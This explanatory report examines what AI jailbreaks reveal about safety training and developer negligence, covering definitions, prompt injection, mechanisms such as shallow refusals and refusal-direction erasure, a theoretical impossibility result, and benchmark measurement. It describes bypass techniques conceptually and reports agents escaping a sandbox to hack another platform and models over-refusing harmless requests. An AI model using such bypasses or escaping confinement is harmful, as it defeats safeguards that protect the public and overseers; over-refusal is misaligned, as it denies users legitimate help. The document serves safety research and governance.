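# Jailbreaks as evidence of weak AI safety training and of negligence

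## Jailbreaks, safety training and the parties involved

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to run software that the manufacturer didn't allow. Users jailbreak a chatbot by rewording, disguising or reframing a request that it would otherwise refuse.

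A successful jailbreak raises the question of what it shows about the model's safety training and its alignment, meaning how closely the model's goals and dispositions match what its developer intends. It also raises the question of when a regulator, an auditor, a court or the public may treat the jailbreak as proof that the developer was careless.

A jailbreak is weaker evidence that a developer was negligent than that its safety training failed. People often conflate the two because a model doing what it was trained to refuse seems to show that the training failed, and failed training seems to show that somebody did the job badly. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes all models as vulnerable in principle. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable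 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If that is right, careful and careless developers alike will have jailbroken models, so a jailbreak alone is not enough to distinguish them. The circumstances might be: how hard the attack was, what it unlocked, what the company had tested beforehand and how it responded. The absence of a jailbreak doesn't prove care either, since a developer can skip testing and happen to have no users who jailbreak its model.

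### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Developers build the model behind a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This gives it a wide range of abilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that the developer may not want some of them. For example, a model that has learned from virology papers may be better at helping with dangerous biology. Developers can filter out such material before pretraining, but Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering at this scale is costly and error-prone, and that whether a text counts as harmful often depends on context.

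Refusals come mostly from fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. The model first imitates examples of good answers. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answers they prefer. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model does much of the comparing, guided by written principles. If the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

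Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that has this aim. Almost all leading developers now include adversarial training in it, which means they construct attacks, including jailbreaks, and train the model to handle them properly. The result is still a learned tendency rather than a list of forbidden topics stored in the model.

Developers therefore put more safeguards around the model. Anthropic names three layers besides safety training: classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic sets its own with a "safety margin", so they also block many requests that are probably innocent. Access controls determine who can use a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with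 fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners in cyber-defence. In offline monitoring, staff or software check records of past use for signs of misuse, and the company can then ban an account or fix a weakness. Engineers call this defence in depth, since an attacker who beats one layer still has to deal with the others.

These layers make it harder to infer from a jailbreak how well the model was trained. If a classifier normally blocks a request that the model would answer, a user who gets the request past the classifier has exposed a fault in the classifier but shown little about whether the model's training worked. Good classifiers can also hide a poorly trained model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry and academic consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) expect systems with added guards to resist jailbreaks better than bare models, and to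 do better still when the underlying model is itself resilient. Interpreting a jailbreak therefore requires knowing whether the attacker faced a bare model or a guarded system.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Published definitions of a jailbreak agree on its basic purpose but differ in scope. NIST defines it as a "direct prompting attack" intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user, working through the ordinary interface. Bengio and colleagues add that the prompts aim at harmful content, which excludes many cases. For example, Anthropic's classifiers block some harmless material as a safety margin, so a user can get past them and obtain only textbook information. The user has still defeated a safeguard, so it makes sense to call this a jailbreak and to ask separately how much harm it could do.

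Some models comply with plainly dangerous requests made in ordinary words, without any trick. Maple and colleagues measure this separately from jailbreaks by sending each system a set of hazardous requests as they stand and then the same requests in disguise. Two systems can do equally well on the plain requests and differ widely on the disguised ones. The text of a prompt does not always show whether it is a jailbreak. Chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data, so a model may comply with a request in Swahili that it would refuse in English. A Swahili speaker who makes that request is using no trick, but an attacker who translates it into Swahili to avoid a refusal is jailbreaking the model, possibly with the same words.

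Prompt injection is the attack most often confused with jailbreaking. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates it with a recruiter who uses an AI system to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, so it may follow the candidate's instruction. NIST notes that a third party carries out this kind of attack, known as indirect prompt injection, and that the system's own user is often the victim.

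*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) separates the cases by who gives an instruction and whether the system may carry it out. A jailbreaker is a legitimate user who asks for something the system should not do in any context. A user who tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal them, commits direct prompt injection. In the CV case, the instruction comes from somebody who has no authority to give one, although approving a CV is an ordinary thing for the system to do. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy instead treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), called a misclassification. Because usage varies, an incident report that uses either term may mean the other, and it is safer to check who typed what.

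Both kinds of attack leave the model unchanged, but anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The usual targets are "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for download, though NIST notes that an attacker can sometimes do the same through services that let customers fine-tune a model. After the retraining, no clever prompt is needed. The developer cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix, and classifiers on its own servers do not protect a model running on somebody else's computer. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the original training data can protect against this kind of retraining ten times as effectively as defences added later, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

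*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of a range of models and found that developers generally do not report how well their models resist such tampering. When a model has been retrained, the question of fault centres less on how it handles prompts and more on the developer's irreversible decision to release the weights.

Finally, a model may do harm that no user sought. The risk is greatest with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits brought in California against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, opens with an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly protected environment, reached the open internet and hacked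 another organisation's platform. The complaint describes this and similar events as models acting "without human intervention". Because no one was trying to defeat the safeguards, such behaviour bears on alignment much more directly than a jailbreak does, and the company has no attacker to share the blame with. It can take some investigation to tell the two kinds of case apart. An agent that deletes a customer's files may have misjudged its task, or it may have read an instruction that somebody planted on a web page.

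### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. Suppose a developer has trained its model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. One user discovers that asking for the plot of a certain sequel makes the model name the murderer in the previous book. This jailbreak is narrow because it works only for that pair of novels. Another user finds a universal jailbreak, a paragraph that makes the model reveal the ending every time, whatever title follows it. A real universal jailbreak, called "Do Anything Now", circulated soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and CNAS reports that users could add it to almost any request on almost any forbidden subject.

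Sources differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. Anthropic calls a prompt universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. CNAS grades jailbreaks by whether they work for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field or for many across several fields. A technique that unlocked everything a model knows about hacking but nothing about biology would be universal in Anthropic's sense but would fall in the middle of the CNAS scale. Breadth within one model is also separate from transfer between models, since a narrow technique may work on several companies' products and a universal one may work only on the product where it was found.

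### The parties

Several parties can contribute to one incident. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on an AI laboratory's model. The laboratory is the developer, or "provider" in EU law, and the travel company is the deployer. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more loosely, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI systems, which would include the travel company. The distinction between developer and deployer matters for fault because the laboratory trains the model, while the travel company chooses what to connect it to and who can use it.

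The user is the person who types the prompts, and becomes an attacker by trying to defeat the safeguards. The victim may be someone with no connection to either company, such as the owner of a computer that the attacker breaks into with the model's help. Sometimes the victim is the user, as with prompt injection, or when someone coaxes a chatbot into giving dangerous advice and then follows it.

Outside testers, with permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. Some work for public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and others are independent researchers who collect a bounty for each flaw they report. Auditors instead check whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard, policy or procedure. They may be private firms or public bodies such as the US Government Accountability Office,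 which works for Congress. Regulators enforce legal rules and can often act before anyone is harmed.

The same organisation can have more than one of these roles. Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Amazon also offers access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

### Negligence and other grounds of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant must prove four elements: that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable company in the same position would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that the claimant suffered damage of a kind the law recognises. A laboratory jailbreak that hurts nobody therefore cannot establish negligence, even if its output is alarming.

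Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Many legal systems apply it to defective products, so a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous flaw even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

Whether a developer has breached a statute depends on what the statute requires. A developer that fails to publish a legally required safety plan has broken the law even if no one has ever jailbroken its model, while one that complies with every such rule might still see its model jailbroken within a day. The nonprofits' complaint rests on a statute, California's Unfair Competition Law, and seeks a court order rather than compensation. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a different kind of suit, in which California's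 attorney general accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. A company that had openly called its model easy to jailbreak would be better placed against a charge of deception than one that had advertised the same model as secure.

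## Why safety training can be bypassed, and whether that shows weak alignment

Safety training makes a model less likely to give a harmful answer, but it usually leaves the model able to give one, and a jailbreak gets the model to do so. In 2023 and 2024, researchers published several explanations of why jailbreaking is often easy. Later work has supported parts of these explanations and corrected others.

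### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker may ask for a reply that opens with an enthusiastic phrase and then answers a dangerous question. The phrase is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model produces it. In pretraining text, eager agreement is rarely followed by an immediate refusal, so the model then tends to continue with the answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%.

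The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training never included. Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not decode them and almost never gave a harmful answer. GPT-4, the more capable model, could decode them and answered about a third. Wei and colleagues therefore doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

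"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested 28 attacks on each of 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Claude withstood all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but this did not protect it from other kinds of attack.

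These success rates describe models from 2023. Working for the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found many for two other companies' models. The explanation, mismatched generalisation, has held up better than the success rates. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for it from combined attacks. A model may resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

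### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training often changes little more than how a reply begins. They studied two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a base version straight from pretraining and a safety-trained version. The safety-trained Llama began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

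Qi and colleagues then forced the base models to begin their replies with refusal phrases like these. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% for the base Llama and from 85% to 1% for the base Gemma. The base models had already learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening words.

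To see whether it does, they compared the two versions of each model token by token along a harmful answer. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as the probabilities differ. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so in the middle of a harmful answer the safety-trained model made nearly the same predictions as the version without safety training.

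Some attacks work so well because refusal depends largely on the first words of the answer. If an attacker can supply those words, as some interfaces have allowed, the model is already past the point where it would have refused. Attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning can exploit the same weakness. Six steps of it on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on the safety-trained Llama from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the opening tokens.

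Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful reply. The example answers people write do not begin to help with a crime and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what would have followed. Qi and colleagues added examples that start harmfully and turn back to a refusal, which made their model more robust to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later found that training a model in stages also affects text further into a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did, on average across three models. Shallow refusals result from particular training methods, so developers can do something about them.

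### A single direction inside the model

As a model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations. Mathematically, such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, r, is a direction in that space. They could then erase the direction from any activation x:

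x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. After this change, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests stopped refusing many of them. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues got these results in 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models kept their other abilities.

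Erasing the direction requires access to the model's internals, so a user of an ordinary chatbot cannot do it. However, Arditi and colleagues found that one family of prompt attacks, which append a nonsensical string of characters to a request, suppresses the same direction.

Later work has shown that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises research by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or impossible to fulfil. Many of these directions differed substantially. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left the models refusing roughly 30%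 to 50% of the unclear and impossible requests. However, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The 2024 paper's practical finding that a small internal change can switch off most of a model's safety refusals therefore still holds.

### The part played by chance

These explanations concern jailbreaks in general, but Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that which particular jailbreaks work on a model depends partly on luck. They took small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the resulting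 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs.

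How *often* a model failed depended much more on the data, which accounted for about half of the variation between models. The overall failure rate is therefore better evidence about a developer's choices than the success of any one prompt. Even if two companies followed the same procedure with equal care, a given prompt might work on one company's model and fail on the other's. The models in this experiment had a billion parameters or fewer, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot.

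### The impossibility theorem

Anthropic's view that full robustness is probably impossible is a judgement from experience. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove something similar mathematically. They treat a language model as a probability distribution P over text and assume that it is a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

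P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone types a prompt. A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, so that some tendency to misbehave remains.
- Sentences from P₋ have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
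- P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. However much text from P₋ has come before, their predictions for the next sentence have an average KL divergence of more than some fixed β.

Under these assumptions, for any ε greater than zero there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs a length of only

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The reasoning is that each sentence typical of P₋ acts as evidence that the text comes from the ill-behaved part. It multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by a factor of about e^β or more, so a few such sentences can outweigh a tiny α. Suppose that α is about one in 500 million, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Training that made the ill-behaved part a million times rarer would add fewer than two sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated values of α and β in this region for Llama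 models. They also showed that a few sentences from a deliberately ill-behaved copy of Llama 2 were enough to turn the safety-trained version's behaviour negative.

They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of safety training, may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour. The first effect would lower α. The second would raise β and shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

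The theorem covers only a model on its own with fixed weights, so it does not prove that attackers can jailbreak every deployed system. It does not account for classifiers, limits on prompt length or bans on abusive accounts. Wolf and colleagues extend it to a system that writes several answers and returns the best-behaved one, which an attacker can jailbreak with only a slightly longer prompt. But that system always returns an answer, whereas a classifier can block every answer.

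The assumptions may also fail. If training removed the ill-behaved part completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem does not imply that a prompt can extract pages of accurate instructions for making a weapon, because the behaviour score covers only the next sentence, and one bigoted remark could score low enough to satisfy the definition. The proof constructs its prompt by drawing sentences from P₋, which a real attacker cannot access directly and has to approximate.

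The theorem therefore gives some support to the idea that careful developers' models will be jailbroken too. It doesn't establish how much effort a jailbreak should take, and the effort required varies greatly between developers.

### Three readings of a jailbreak

When a model produces something its developer trained it to refuse, there are three possible interpretations. The first is *surface refusal*, in which the model never acquired a disposition to avoid harm and only learned to decline requests that resemble those in its training. The second is *misperception*, in which the model has the disposition but fails to detect the harm in an unusual prompt, much as an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after someone has altered a few pixels. The third is *missing context*, in which the request is acceptable from some people but not others, and the model cannot tell who is asking.

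These readings lead to different predictions. If refusals are superficial, a model should recognize internally that a request is harmful and comply anyway. If attacks make the model misperceive the request, the internal signs that it recognizes harm should weaken when an attack succeeds. If the problem is missing context, jailbreaks should mostly unlock requests that have legitimate uses, and checking who the users are should help more than further training.

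To test whether models recognise harmful requests, Timm and colleagues asked four models to label 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks as harmful or harmless, without answering them. Of the 1,440 ratings, 1,439 were "harmful". Two of the models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still answered many such requests under a jailbreak, so their compliance was not due to lacking the concept of a harmful request.

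This result is weaker evidence against misperception than it looks. The models rated the requests in plain form, and a model might recognise that a plain request is harmful but miss this when the same request is disguised. Timm and colleagues also counted a request as rated "harmful" whenever the rating was blocked or refused. When they asked Claude Fable 5 to answer the plain requests instead of rating them, Anthropic's system blocked every one before the model could respond, so Fable 5's perfect rating score may reflect Anthropic's classifiers more than the model.

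The same report includes a more informative comparison, in which Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times with no jailbreak. In one set of 36 requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, Grok 4.5 rated all 36 "harmful", yet it answered seven of them at least once. Those requests weren't disguised, so a failure to recognize them as harmful is a poor explanation. The numbers are small, though, and such failures were rare across all four models.

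Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured a model's activations during attacks to test whether it still recognizes a harmful request in disguise. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and placed both in the same role-play. When the attack worked, the activations still separated the harmful request from the harmless one while the model was processing the request, but the separation weakened just before the reply began. Reversing some of the internal changes caused by the role-play made the model refuse again. This fits surface refusal, since the model still registered the harm, but the harm had lost much of its influence on the answer.

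*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. A role-play attack left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and one that hid the request in computer code suppressed both. The last two attacks look more like failures to detect harm, at least while the model is processing the prompt.

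But the harmfulness signal returned as the model wrote its answer, strongly for role-play and rewording and moderately for computer code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that signs of harm in a model's activations became clearer as a harmful reply continued. A model that fails to detect harm in a prompt therefore often detects it later and continues anyway, which is evidence that misperception is not the complete explanation.

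Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals rose together, both when reading a prompt and when writing a reply. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the average attack success rate by more than three quarters without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in the connection between detecting harm and refusing, which developers can strengthen.

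None of this shows what a model values. "Recognition" in these experiments means only that activations differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests. A model could represent a request as one its developer wants it to refuse without being disposed to avoid the harm itself. It could also be disposed to avoid the harm but more strongly disposed to follow instructions, as the idea of competing objectives suggests. The measurements fit both possibilities, and they come from open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

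The analogy with image classifiers is imperfect. Wei and colleagues point out that an altered image causes a model to make an error, while a jailbreak draws out an ability the model already has. A jailbroken model that writes working malware has done the task correctly, but its safety training has failed to make it refuse.

Missing context explains a separate group of cases. Anthropic treats a request as ambiguous if it clearly concerns cybersecurity but could serve defence, such as a request to find weaknesses in a program. The program's owner and a criminal might type the same words. Better training cannot establish who is asking, but access controls can, and Anthropic used them when it limited Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Anthropic says the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 unlocked only routine defensive work. Missing context does not explain the requests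 in FAR.AI's test, which the models rated as ones that a responsible assistant should refuse.

A jailbreak is therefore strongest as evidence of weak alignment when the request was plainly harmful. It is weaker evidence when the attacker thoroughly disguised the request, and very weak evidence when an honest user might have asked the same thing.

### Resistance as a property of the whole system

How hard a model is to jailbreak often depends more on the safeguards around it than on the model itself. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a difference in how easily they can be misused comes from their safeguards, not from the model's goals.

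Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, from early 2025, tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 86% of them succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with classifiers. But according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%, and participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against it.

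*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026) reported on an improved system. Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This leaves open the possibility that an attack got detailed answers to some of the questions, or vague answers to all of them. Because the improvement came from added layers of defense, it is not evidence that Anthropic had aligned the underlying model any better.

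A model and its safeguards are not entirely separate. The 2026 system includes probes, small classifiers that take the model's own activations as input. If those activations contain a signal of harm but the model complies anyway, a probe can detect the signal and trigger a block. The whole system then refuses reliably even though the model alone might not.

### Resisting jailbreaks without being aligned

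A model can also resist jailbreaks and still be misaligned. Jailbreak tests measure whether a user can obtain forbidden content, not what a model does when nobody is attacking it. Better refusals would not necessarily have stopped the OpenAI agents that hacked another organisation's platform in July 2026, since no user had asked them to.

A model can also resist jailbreaks because it refuses too broadly. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 withstood every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. It had apparently learned to refuse the format regardless of the request.

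Some kinds of safety training seem to carry over to new situations better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much further, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

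These experiments suggest how a good jailbreak score could mislead, although they did not involve jailbreaks. A developer who trains a model on attacks like those in a well-known test may get a model that passes the test but behaves no better elsewhere. So even if a model resists jailbreaks well, an auditor who wants to know how it will behave as an unsupervised agent has to test that directly. The experiments also suggest that surface refusal is avoidable, since some training changed behaviour in situations it had not covered.

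## What a jailbreak test measures and how far its result carries

A jailbreak test reduces many conversations with a model to one number, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce a response judged harmful. The number depends on the model's safeguards and on which harmful requests the testers chose, which attacks they used, how many tries they allowed, how they judged the replies and how much success they required. Two tests of the same model can therefore give very different results even if neither contains a mistake.

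### Choosing the requests and the attacks

Testers start with a list of requests that a model should refuse, but some published lists include requests that it has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, which is weak evidence of danger if many of the answers were harmless.

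For FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues assembled 360 requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests whose content is dangerous no matter who asks, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. Two outside experts rated each technical request, and they agreed less about those in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap more.

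Maple and colleagues chose 264 "seed" prompts for the MLCommons benchmark, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, from a public set of about 12,000. They kept prompts that at least two of 12 trial systems had answered unsafely. Among these, they favoured the ones that most systems had handled safely, so an attack has some safe behaviour to break down. Because of this selection, the seeds are not a random sample of harmful requests.

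The testers then apply attacks to the requests. Most attacks have many variants, and a published success rate may describe only the best one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of two attacks with reported rates of 80% and 50%, where the first rate may be an extreme and the second close to the attack's average. The two rates would then not be comparable. Maple and colleagues tried different settings on a small set of development prompts and used the most successful settings, so their results also lean towards each attack's best performance.

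### How many tries

If each try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries and 95% in 300. Two testers could therefore report success rates of 1% and 95% for the same attack on the same model, only because the first allowed one try and the second allowed 300.

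Many studies count a request as a success if any try works, so the number of tries affects the score. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison in which a new attack scored 89% against a Llama 2 model and an older attack scored 31%. The new attack produced 392 replies to each request and succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the older attack got one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include a harmful one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other.

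Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer without any jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model in their original wording. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, half of the requests got at least one reply that an automated judge rated specific and convincing enough to count as a success. They also compared two attacks on another small model, Vicuna-7B. Changing the number and arrangement of tries lowered the first attack's score from 64% to 16% and raised the second's from 32% to 66%.

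Real tries are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Suppose a model always answers one of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 99. The attack's average success rate is 1%, but 300 tries at every request will still get only that one answered. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt can do much better than the formula predicts. A developer who notices the attempts can also end them early by banning the account.

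Even so, the formula helps in interpreting small percentages. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the first model and about 50 on the second.

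### Who judges the replies

A person or, more often, another AI model must decide whether each reply counts as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues applied three automated judges to attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers then read the final Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection procedure had picked. In 31 of 50 cases, the model had translated the request back into English without refusing or helping.

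Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors change a result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose that 50% of the replies from each of two systems are harmful. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the first looks much safer. Other researchers found a similar problem in practice. Two common kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

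Timm and colleagues counted a reply as a successful jailbreak only if three automated checks agreed that it complied, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail. Against human labels on 600 replies, the combined checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The paper's jailbreak counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

### The MLCommons benchmark and the Resilience Gap

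An attack success rate alone does not reveal how much the attack contributed, which is why Maple and colleagues test each request both plain and disguised. They ran their 264 seed prompts on eight open-weight systems. Their results cover 11 attacks, each a single message with no follow-up. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies without attack − share of safe replies under attack

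Under attack, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The attacks made the most difference where systems had been safest. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, although the first figure represents only three of 192 replies. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Role-play and template attacks worked best, with an average success rate of 35.7%, while encodings and similar tricks stayed below 15%.

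The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Maple and colleagues call the difference preliminary because they tested so few systems. One of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate one attack and select the settings for others, which may have exaggerated its gap.

Three of the larger systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have recognised the attacks and refused them. They may also have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or the judge may have failed to understand their replies. The benchmark does not separate these explanations, so a negative gap is not proof of good safety training.

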